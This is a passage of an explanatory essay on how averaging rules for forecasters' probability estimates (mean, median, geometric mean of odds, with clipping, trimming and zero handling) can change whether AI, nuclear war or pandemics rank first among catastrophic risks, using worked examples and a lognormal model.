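# Does the way estimates are averaged decide which catastrophe ranks first? AI, nuclear and biological risk under the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

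## From many guesses to one ranking

Rankings of global catastrophic risks order dangers such as artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and pandemics by how likely each is to kill a large part of humanity. Several of these dangers have no past cases to count, so researchers ask many people to estimate the probability of each risk. The respondents may be specialists in a risk, members of the public, or superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. A formula called the pooling rule combines all the probabilities for one risk into a single number, the pooled estimate. The ranking lists the risks in order of their pooled estimates, so AI ranking above nuclear war means only that the pooled estimate for AI is larger.

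Official bodies now use such numbers. In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to human health in this century. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission set malicious AI and nuclear conflict apart from the other 15 because of their "extinction potential", and that it wants governments to fund health systems ready for such threats. The commission had no historical record to model extinction from. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that it took its probabilities for AI from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. These were 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, both for human extinction by 2100.

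The United Nations asked 1,300 people in government, business and civil society to rate 28 risks for its 2026 Global Risk Report. Secretary-General António Guterres called the result "evidence that must inform our choices", according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). Economists also use pooled estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) feeds the tournament's pandemic forecasts into a model of what scientific progress is worth if it also brings new dangers. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, defends the practice in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, arguing that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, but implicit ones.

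A pooled estimate can describe what a typical member of a group thinks, or it can be a forecast, the best single probability that anyone can extract from the group's answers. A government might multiply such a forecast by the number of lives at stake. People often confuse these two uses, but an estimate that describes the group well may be a poor forecast.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (0% to 100%) that expresses how likely a person thinks an event is. The odds of an event with probability p are p divided by the probability that it does not happen, or p/(1−p). A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

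| Probability | As a chance | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 (0.111) | −0.95 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 (0.0101) | −2.00 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 (about 0.000001) | −6.00 |

Raising 10 to the power of the log-odds gives the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. Log-odds of −3 give odds of 0.001 and a probability of 0.0999%, so for small risks the odds and the probability are nearly equal. An event at 50% has log-odds of 0, and one at 99% has log-odds of about +2. Some respondents answer zero, which is awkward because log-odds fall without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a probability of zero has no log-odds.

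Which answers are close together depends on the scale. In percentage points, 1% is less than one point from 0.0001% and nine points from 10%. On the log-odds scale, where each step is a tenfold change in the odds, 1% is four steps from 0.0001% and only about one step from 10%.

Percentage points and log-odds are both useful for measuring differences between probabilities. Percentage points show how much the expected number of deaths changes. If the event would kill all 8 billion people, cutting its probability from 10% to 1% lowers expected deaths by 720 million, while cutting it from 1% to one in a million lowers them by only another 80 million. Log-odds show how much evidence it takes to change a person's estimate. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by the number of times more probable that evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Moving from 1% to 10%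 takes a factor of 11, and moving from one in a million to 1% takes a factor of about 10,000.

### Nothing to count

A weather forecaster's probabilities are easy to check by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Some natural risks allow a similar check. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the published figures in *Extinction of the human species*. Astronomers who track large asteroids put the chance that one more than a kilometre wide will strike in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000, and the long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that the yearly extinction risk from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000.

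Nobody can make such a calculation for advanced AI or for an engineered pathogen that does not yet exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh separates the difficulties. Some events are so rare that there is little evidence about them, some developments have no precedent, and some catastrophes would arise from several risks acting together. For the unprecedented ones researchers must fall back mainly on expert judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known figures are of this kind: a chance of one in six of existential catastrophe within a century, with one in ten from unaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord offers them as the right order of magnitude and no more. (A ranking by one author needs no pooling rule, which may be part of its appeal.)

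Waiting will not settle the matter either. Suppose one person puts AI extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at one in a million. If humanity is still here in 2100, the first person gave that outcome a 90% probability and the second gave it nearly 100%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If humanity is gone, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A proxy would be an earlier event that can be checked and whose forecasts show who is right about the later one.

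### Why answers about AI lie so far apart

Estimates differ because there is no observed frequency to base them on, and on AI they differ very widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a figure of more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The low answers are easy to overlook because they all look like zero on an ordinary chart. Among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the highest answer on AI extinction by 2100 was about a hundred billion times the lowest one above zero.

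Part of the spread in AI estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. An AI catastrophe is usually imagined as a chain in which someone builds a very capable system, it has harmful goals, people fail to stop it, and the result is fatal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its estimates from four such probabilities. In a sceptical scenario that it links with LeCun, it sets one at 0.5 and the other three at 0.01. Simply multiplying four probabilities gives 66% if each is 0.9, 0.01% if each is 0.1, and less than one in a million if each is 0.03. People who differ by a factor of nine at each link therefore end up more than 6,000-fold apart.

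Experts also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps, one that sees a controllable tool and one that sees an uncontrollable agent. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least worried. This could be because learning about these ideas makes people worry, or just as easily because worried people are more likely to read about them.

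People also have little practice with tiny probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer (the middle one when all are in order) was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Some of the difference between two people's estimates may therefore be noise from turning a vague feeling into a number.

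Nuclear war leaves less room for disagreement than AI does. About 12,500 nuclear weapons exist, and although climate modellers dispute how severe the famine after a large exchange would be, they are arguing about the same models of soot and sunlight. The superforecasters' answers on nuclear extinction still spanned several powers of ten, but they were closer together than their answers on AI.

A set of values has heavy tails when a few of them lie many times above or below the middle one. Adult height has light tails, because the tallest person in a town is less than twice as tall as the middle one. Wealth has heavy tails, since the richest person may own thousands of times what the middle one owns. Estimates of AI risk also have heavy tails, but they stretch in both directions, and unequally. If the middle estimate is 0.4%, the highest can be at most 250 times as large, because probabilities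 stop at 100%, while the lowest can be any number of times smaller.

### What has to stay the same

We can attribute a ranking to the pooling rule only if the estimates for both risks assume the same severity of outcome and the same deadline, and come from the same people. Changing any one of these can reorder the list even under the same rule.

**Severity.** In the 2022 tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. One definition of catastrophe that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites needs only 10 million deaths, about an eightieth of the tournament's threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" in discussions of AI may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. The probability depends heavily on which outcome is meant. According to *Announcing "Forecasting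 Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The probability also drops much more sharply from catastrophe to extinction for some risks than for others. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 4% for nuclear war and 2.13% for AI. For extinction by 2100, it was 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.38% for AI. Nuclear war therefore ranks first for catastrophe and AI ranks first for extinction, even though the forecasters, the date and the averaging rule are the same. This is probably because a nuclear war could starve billions and still leave survivors, whereas a hostile AI might leave none.

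**Time horizon.** If the outcome is still extinction but the date moves from 2100 to 2030, the superforecasters' medians again rank nuclear war above AI, at 0.001% against 0.0001%. Nuclear weapons could be used at any time, whereas the AI systems that worried people in 2022 had yet to be built. Press coverage often mixes dates. Anderson, for example, notes that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is over three times the 3% from the Lancet Commission's AI specialists, but Hubinger was speaking of the next decade and the specialists of the period to 2100. The difference in periods makes the gap wider than the ratio suggests, and the comparison is also between one person's estimate and a group's median.

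**Group of respondents.** The AI specialists' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, left both groups about where they had started. Taking each risk's number from whoever seems best informed about it can produce a ranking that no group holds. For example, the AI specialists' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' median for nuclear war was 4%. Combining these figures puts AI first by a wide margin, although the superforecasters themselves ranked nuclear war first.

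Ranking threats by harm is different from ranking them by probability, since a threat can cause the loss of more years of life without being more probable. The Lancet Commission measures its threats in years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the commission's totals up to 2100 as 10.4 billion years for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. These totals do not show that AI is the more probable threat, although the report's headline translates as "*The Lancet* warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity".

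### What the rule can still change

This example holds all three features fixed and varies only the rule. Three imaginary people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, 1% and 0.0001%, and all three put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 2%. Any sensible rule pools the nuclear estimates to 2%. For AI, the arithmetic mean (the sum of the probabilities divided by three) is 3.67%, so AI ranks first. The median is 1%, so nuclear ranks first. The geometric mean of odds, which averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability, is 0.10%, so nuclear again ranks first, at 19 times the AI figure.

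The three invented answers show only that such a reversal is possible. Does it also happen with real respondents' answers about AI, nuclear war and pandemics? If so, which averaging rule should people trust when estimates differ this much?

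## What each rule does with extreme answers

With five forecasters and three risks, each of the three rules can put a different risk first, and the arithmetic is still short enough to follow by hand. Suppose the five give these chances of a catastrophe by 2100:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.0001% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Ben | 0.1% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Cara | 1% | 3% | 2.8% |
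| Dan | 10% | 4% | 2.8% |
| Eve | 40% | 5% | 2.8% |

The people and the numbers are imaginary. The AI answers run from one in a million to 40%, while the nuclear answers differ by a factor of five. The pandemic answers are all 2.8%, so every rule gives 2.8% as the pooled estimate.

### The arithmetic mean

Statisticians also call the arithmetic mean the linear pool. For n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

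pooled estimate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The mean estimate for AI is (0.0001% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 40%) / 5 = 10.2%. For nuclear war it is (1% + 2% + 3% + 4% + 5%) / 5 = 3%. AI ranks first, at more than three times the nuclear figure.

Nearly all of the AI estimate comes from two people. Eve's 40% contributes 8 of the 10.2 percentage points and Dan's 10% contributes 2, while Ann, Ben and Cara together contribute 0.22. If Eve lowered her estimate to 3%, the AI estimate would fall to 2.82% and nuclear war would rank first. If Ann raised hers a thousandfold, from one in a million to 0.1%, the AI estimate would rise by only 0.02 of a percentage point.

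Since no probability is below zero, the mean can never be lower than the highest answer divided by the number of forecasters. One person in ten who says 50% therefore holds the pooled estimate at 5% or more, whatever the other nine say. If the nine all say 0.1%, the mean is 5.09%, and if they all say one in a billion, it is 5.00%. A millionfold change in nine of the ten answers moves the result by less than a tenth of a point. (For an event that most people think nearly certain, the lowest answers have this power instead.)

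A high answer can pull the mean up sharply even if it is only a slip. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random error tends to push the average towards 50% because the probability scale is compressed at both ends. Suppose two people both believe 0.1%, but one mistakenly writes 10%, a hundred times too high, and the other 0.001%, a hundred times too low. The mean is 5%, fifty times what either of them believes. If their answers are averaged on the log-odds scale instead, the two errors almost cancel and the pooled estimate is 0.105%.

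*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that malicious or uninformed forecasters can also distort the mean when all forecasts have equal weight. A common remedy is to give more weight to forecasters with good track records, but no forecaster has a track record on human extinction.

### The median

With an odd number of forecasters, the median is the middle answer, so with five it is the third from the bottom. That is 1% for AI and 3% for nuclear war. Nuclear war now ranks first, the pandemic second and AI last.

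The median stays the same however far the other answers are from the middle one. Ann could say one in a trillion and Eve 99%, and the median for AI would still be 1%. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton recommended the median for this reason. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* describes an article he published in *Nature* in 1907 about juries that set damages and committees that set grants. Each member ought to have equal authority, but under the mean a member gains influence by naming an absurd sum. *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of the same biography, quotes Galton's complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". The chapter adds that any figure other than the median is either too high or too low for a majority of the voters. People would disagree about whether Ann or Eve is the crank on AI, but they can use the median without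 deciding.

Sometimes, though, the person with the extreme answer is right. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that resistance to outliers helps only if the outliers do not point towards the true outcome. If they do, the median does worse than the mean. Eve may know of a danger the other four have missed, but her 40% affects the median no more than 1.1% would.

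The median can also jump when a panel splits into two camps. If 51 people say 0.1% and 50 say 10%, the median is 0.1%. If one person then moves from 0.1% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%.

With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the average of the two middle answers, which requires another averaging rule. If Cara drops out, the two middle answers on AI are 0.1% and 10%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which puts AI ahead of nuclear war, but their geometric mean of odds is 1.04%, which leaves AI last.

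The medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes together either. Suppose three people each put the chance of a catastrophe at 9%, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to a pandemic. The median for each cause is zero, while the overall median is 9%. The arithmetic mean is 3% for each cause, and the three means add up to 9%.

### The geometric mean of odds

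The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For odds, this gives

pooled odds = [p₁/(1−p₁) × p₂/(1−p₂) × … × pₙ/(1−pₙ)]^(1/n).

It is easier to average the log-odds, which gives the same result. In base 10, the steps for the example are:

| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's log-odds | −6.000 | −1.996 |
| Ben's log-odds | −3.000 | −1.690 |
| Cara's log-odds | −1.996 | −1.510 |
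| Dan's log-odds | −0.954 | −1.380 |
| Eve's log-odds | −0.176 | −1.279 |
| Average log-odds | −2.425 | −1.571 |
| Pooled odds | 0.00376 | 0.0269 |
| Pooled estimate | 0.37% | 2.6% |

The pandemic, still at 2.8%, now ranks first. The three rules therefore produce three different winners from the same fifteen answers:

| Rule | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.2% | 3% | 2.8% | AI |
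| Median | 1% | 3% | 2.8% | Nuclear war |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.37% | 2.6% | 2.8% | Pandemic |

The pandemic replaces nuclear war in first place under the geometric mean of odds because even a modest spread in the nuclear answers lowers their average slightly. Those answers are spaced evenly around 3% in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale 1% is further below 3% than 5% is above it.

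Under the geometric mean of odds, if one of n forecasters changes their odds by a factor of k, the pooled odds change by a factor of k^(1/n). Suppose Ann, one of five forecasters, lowers her AI answer from one in a million to one in a billion. This divides the pooled odds by about four, and the AI estimate falls from 0.37% to 0.094%. The arithmetic mean would fall by 0.00002 percentage points. In a panel of a hundred, the same change by one person would lower the pooled odds by only about 7%.

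The geometric mean of odds is equally sensitive to extreme high and low answers. If Eve raised her answer from 40% to 99.99%, the pooled odds would rise nearly sevenfold. But for catastrophic risks, far more people give answers near one in a million than near 99.9999%, so in practice extreme answers mostly pull the result down.

In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%. The arithmetic mean is about 25% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3%. They consider 3% sensible if both experts are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. A calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have strong evidence, while one who says 50% has none in either direction.

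Neyman and Roughgarden also show how much depends on that assumption. They wanted an algorithm that learns from past results how much weight each expert deserves, under a scoring rule with no upper limit on the penalty for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. If experts may say anything, no such algorithm can guarantee good results. An expert with half the weight can lower the pooled estimate too by giving a minute probability to the event that occurs, causing a loss that later successes never make up. They therefore assume that the experts are at least roughly calibrated, which nobody can check for Ann's estimate of one in a million.

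Under the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other answers are. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and notes that the arithmetic mean gives nobody such a veto. Similarly, an answer of exactly 100% makes the pooled estimate 100%. If one person answers zero and another answers 100%, the formula is undefined.

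### Two published AI estimates

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) collects groups of past cases that might resemble the arrival of AI more capable than humans. One group covers the share of resources that a newly dominant species takes over, with humans as the main example. Its entries run from less than one in ten billion to 50%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 5.99% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%, about 425 times smaller. Another group, on how often products such as cars and drugs have serious defects, has an arithmetic mean of 2.29% and a geometric mean of 0.0645%. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean therefore reverses which group gives the higher figure.

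Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough, and the exact ratios call for caution. In another group, on the share of the economy that AI might take over, the weighted arithmetic mean is 30.5% although the smallest entry is 34.3%, which is impossible if the weights add up to one. One would still expect a very large gap from entries that span nearly ten orders of magnitude.

The other estimate comes from Bates's simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which generated a large set of synthetic forecasts of an AI catastrophe. The headline figure was their geometric mean of odds, 1.6%. In the online discussion, a reader pointed out that the arithmetic mean was 9.65%, six times as high. Bates mildly preferred the lower figure but thought neither was a good substitute for showing the whole spread.

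### Why the geometric mean needs odds

The same reader had first supposed that Bates used the geometric mean of the probabilities, and objected with an example. A fair coin toss determines which of two biased coins to toss next, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads on the second toss is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.95%. Tails also gets 9.95%, so the two chances add up to about 20% instead of 100%. Bates replied that the essay had used odds, which remove this inconsistency. The geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

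Rescaling the two figures so that they add up to 100% solves the problem too, and the result is always the same as with odds. Let G be the geometric mean of everyone's probabilities that the event happens, and H the geometric mean of everyone's probabilities that it does not:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

H = [(1−p₁) × (1−p₂) × … × (1−pₙ)]^(1/n)

Unless all the forecasters agree, G and H add up to less than 1. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of G/(G + H) that the event happens and H/(G + H) that it doesn't. The odds are the first divided by the second, or G/H. This equals the nth root of the product of all the terms p/(1−p), which is the geometric mean of odds.

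For the five AI answers, G is 0.331% and H is 88.2%, which add up to 88.5%. Dividing G by this sum gives 0.37%, as before. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the two descriptions as equivalent and describes the odds version as perhaps more natural. The technical name for both is the logarithmic pool.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the rescaling can make the result depend on how the outcomes are divided up. The philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Geometric Pooling* that one can define the logarithmic pool only for a specified list of outcomes. In another of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples, one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and a second gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives the first outcome 2.7%. If we merge the second and third outcomes before pooling, the first outcome gets 1.96%,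 although neither expert has changed any opinion. The arithmetic mean gives it 25% both times.

A survey that asks about each risk separately offers two outcomes each time, catastrophe or no catastrophe. If it instead asked respondents to divide 100% among AI, nuclear war, a pandemic and no catastrophe, the geometric mean could give a different number for AI even if each respondent's beliefs stayed the same.

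### Zeros

A single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, so analysts who use it need a policy for zeros. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* mentions replacing a zero with "an arbitrarily small value". *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* recommends moving answers of zero or one slightly away from the ends of the scale. Freitas-Groff replaces them with the next most extreme value in the set. Analysts can also leave the zeros out.

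For the arithmetic mean, the size of a small replacement hardly matters. For the geometric mean of odds it matters a great deal. Suppose Ann answers zero on AI instead of one in a million:

| Treatment of Ann's zero | AI under the geometric mean of odds | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0 | third |
| Replace it with one in a billion | 0.094% | third |
| Replace it with one in a million | 0.37% | third |
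| Replace it with 0.01% | 0.94% | third |
| Replace it with the next-lowest answer, 0.1% | 1.5% | third |
| Leave it out | 2.9% | first |

No replacement value is neutral, however small, because a smaller one would always lower the result further, towards zero. If the analyst leaves the answer out instead, Ann can raise the pooled estimate by becoming more sceptical. When she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, AI ranked last. When she calls it impossible and the analyst drops her answer, the pooled estimate is almost eight times as high and AI ranks first, just ahead of the pandemic.

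Dropping the zero also raises the median AI answer from 1% to 5.5%, which again puts AI first. The four remaining answers are 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%, and 5.5% is the arithmetic mean of the middle two.

The best way to treat a zero depends partly on what the respondent meant. A person may enter zero because the form rounds to whole percentages, because the true answer seems too small to bother with, or because the event seems impossible. A tiny replacement value suits an event judged impossible better than an answer that was rounded down, but an analyst can't tell from the zero alone which reason applies.

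### Clipping and trimming

Clipping sets a floor and a ceiling and moves any answer outside them to the nearest limit. This replaces zeros and limits the influence of answers such as one in a billion. With a floor of 0.1%, Ann's AI answer rises to 0.1% and the geometric mean of odds becomes 1.5%. With a floor of 1%, Ann's and Ben's answers both become 1%, and the pooled estimate is 3.6%. The nuclear and pandemic answers don't change, so AI moves from last place to first. The ranking changes at a floor of about 0.51%. A questionnaire that accepts nothing below 1% has the same effect, and its results don't show that Ann would have given a lower answer.

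The same 1% floor raises the arithmetic mean for AI only from 10.2% to 10.6% and does not change the median. A low ceiling would affect the arithmetic mean most. If the analyst judged answers above 10% not credible, Eve's 40% would become 10% and the mean for AI would drop to 4.2%.

Trimming removes the extreme answers, usually the same number from each end. If we remove the highest and lowest answers for each risk, the arithmetic mean for AI falls from 10.2% to 3.7%, but AI still ranks first. Under the geometric mean of odds, AI rises to 1.0% and nuclear war rises from 2.6% to 2.9%. Nuclear war therefore overtakes the pandemic, even though the answers we removed for nuclear war, 1% and 5%, were not outlandish. Trimming as far as possible, by removing two answers from each end, leaves only the median.

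Trimming can also remove the middle estimates instead of the extremes. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews both kinds, mainly for forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of values. Removing the outer forecasts narrows the combined range and can correct underconfidence, while removing the moderate ones widens it and can correct overconfidence. On the AI question, removing Cara's 1% would raise the arithmetic mean to 12.5% and lower the geometric mean of odds to 0.29%, widening the gap between them.

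Trimming made a large difference to a forecast of nuclear risk early in the war in Ukraine. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, combined eight forecasters' estimates of the risk of dying from a nuclear explosion in London within the next month. After leaving out the most extreme forecast on either side, the group put the risk at 24 micromorts, or 24 in a million, with a range of 7 to 61. For someone with about 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours.

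The eight forecasts ranged from less than a minute to about two days, or from below 0.04 micromorts to about 110. Leaving out the highest and lowest cut the spread from more than 2,800-fold to about ninefold. If 24 micromorts was the geometric mean of the other six, putting the two back would lower it to 13 or less, because the lowest forecast was much further from the rest, in ratio, than the highest. Samotsvety stated the exclusion next to the headline number.

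Leaving someone out amounts to giving them a weight of zero. An analyst who can set weights after seeing the answers can get almost any result between the lowest and the highest. Neyman and Roughgarden mention two experts at 90% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 70%, and an analyst could get the same figure from the logarithmic pool by giving the first expert 39% of the weight. They therefore require their algorithm to set its weights before it sees the forecasts. Survey researchers can take the same precaution by choosing the floor, the trimming rule and the treatment of zeros before they see the answers.

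## When two risks change places

If every forecaster puts AI above nuclear war, changing the rule cannot reverse the ranking, because all three rules then put AI first too.

If every respondent gives AI a higher probability than nuclear war, all three methods rank AI first. Under the arithmetic mean, the pooled AI estimate minus the pooled nuclear estimate equals the average of the respondents' own differences, which are all positive. The same reasoning works for the geometric mean of odds, using differences in log-odds. For the median, suppose seven people answer and their median for AI is 3%. At least four of them gave AI 3% or less, and each of those four gave nuclear war a lower figure. At least four of the seven nuclear estimates are therefore below 3%, so the nuclear median is too.

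The three rules can give the same ranking even when forecasters disagree about which risk is greater. If the AI answers and the nuclear answers are each sorted from lowest to highest, ignoring who gave them, and every AI answer is above the nuclear answer in the same position, AI ranks first under all three rules. The ranking can therefore reverse only if the sorted lists cross, as they did between the third and fourth places in the five-forecaster example.

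### How far unanimity goes

Philosophers use the term "unanimity preservation" for a weaker property than this. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), it requires only that if everyone holds exactly the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities are the same as theirs. It doesn't apply when people all think AI is the likelier danger but give different numbers.

In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) study the stronger requirement that the group's ordering must follow any comparison its members share. Under one of their conditions, if everyone thinks an AI catastrophe is at least as likely as nuclear war, and one person thinks it is more likely, the group must also rank it as more likely. The median fails this condition. If three people estimate the AI and nuclear risks at 1% and 1%, 2%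 and 2%, and 10% and 3%, nobody ranks nuclear war higher and one person ranks AI higher, but both medians are 2%.

The geometric mean of odds passes as long as the survey asks about each risk separately. It can fail badly when a survey splits one risk into parts. Suppose the three outcomes in Neyman and Roughgarden's example are possible causes of the next catastrophe:

| | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | AI |
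|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.04% | 49.98% | 49.98% |
| Second expert | 49.98% | 0.04% | 49.98% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.7% | 2.7% | 94.6% |

Both experts think a pandemic of one kind or the other is slightly more likely than AI, at 50.02% against 49.98%. The pool gives AI 94.6%, because each expert puts the probability of a different kind of pandemic near zero. This fits a theorem that McCarthy and colleagues generalise. Under some technical conditions, group probabilities that preserve every comparison the members agree on, including comparisons between combined events, must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, which is a linear pool.

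It is less clear that a group should respect every comparison its members share. In an example from the same paper, someone draws a ball from an urn containing one red, one yellow and one blue ball. One person secretly learns that the ball is not red, and another that it is not yellow. Each now gives blue a 50% chance, although their combined information shows that the ball is blue. If the urn held three red, three yellow and two blue balls, each would put blue at 40% and think it less likely than not, but their combined information would still show that the ball is blue. No averaging rule can reach that conclusion, because the average of 40% and 40% is 40%. McCarthy and colleagues reply that their conditions are meant for cases where the private information is unavailable or everyone already has it. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months exchanging arguments, so they probably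 came closer to sharing all their information than people who fill in a survey alone.

### How much extra spread reverses a ranking

When the lists do cross, the mean and the median can rank the two risks differently. We can estimate how much spread this takes with a standard model, the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) explain in *Analyzing lognormal data* that this shape can arise when many influences multiply. When they simulated 1,000 throws of four dice, the sums were symmetrically distributed, but the products had a long tail to the right. Estimates of AI risk made by multiplying the probabilities of each step in a chain of events might have a similar tail.

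Let m be the median answer and σ the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the answers. (On this scale a factor of ten is 2.3 units.) Each answer can be written as

p = m × exp(σz),

where z follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is m times the average of exp(σz). The bell curve weights each value of z in proportion to exp(−z²/2), so the exponent to deal with is σz − z²/2. Completing the square gives

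σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2.

The last term describes the same bell curve moved σ units to the right, and its total area is still 1. Only the first term is left, so

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The shifted curve also shows which answers the mean depends on. Half of it comes from people more than σ standard deviations above the middle, and they soon become very few:

| σ | About two-thirds of answers lie within this factor of the median | Mean divided by median | Share of people who supply half the mean |
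|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 31% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | 0.13% |

Now suppose the nuclear median is R times the AI median, so that nuclear war ranks first under the median. AI ranks first under the mean if

exp(σ²(AI)/2) > R × exp(σ²(nuclear)/2).

Taking logarithms and doubling both sides gives the reversal condition:

σ²(AI) − σ²(nuclear) > 2 ln R.

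If R = 2 and σ(nuclear) = 1, the AI mean is higher than the nuclear mean only when σ²(AI) exceeds 1 + 2 ln 2, or about 2.39, which puts σ(AI) above about 1.55. With medians of 1% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, both means are 3.3% at that threshold. About two-thirds of the nuclear answers are then within a factor of 2.7 of their median, and about two-thirds of the AI answers are within a factor of 4.7 of theirs. If σ(AI) rises to 2, the AI mean is 7.4%, more than twice the nuclear mean.

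Because R enters only through its logarithm, even a large lead in the medians takes surprisingly little extra spread to overturn. With σ(nuclear) still at 1, the thresholds are:

| Nuclear median divided by AI median | σ(AI) must exceed | Two-thirds of AI answers then lie within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 11 |
| 100 | 3.20 | 24 |

If people disagree equally about AI and nuclear war, the mean and the median rank the two risks in the same order, however wide the disagreement is, because the shared spread cancels out. The order is also the same if the risk with the higher median has the wider spread.

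An epidemic forecast shows roughly how the formula behaves on a real heavy tail. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the pooled distribution for monkeypox infections in 2022 had a median of about 248,000 and a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. The spread here is over possible numbers of infections, but the arithmetic is the same. If the distribution were lognormal, these figures would imply a σ of 2.3 and a mean about 15 times the median. The post *metaculus and medians* calculates the mean from the published curve and gets 7 times the median when it follows the curve to the 95th percentile, and 19 times when it continues to the 99th. Nearly two-thirds of the larger figure comes from the top 5% of the distribution. The post suggests that the forecasters had thought carefully about the middle of the curve and very little about the tail.

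### Where the formula fails

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it includes impossible probabilities above 100%. With a median of 1% and σ = 3, the formula gives a mean of 90%, but half of that mean would have to come from answers above 1% × exp(9), or about 8,100%.

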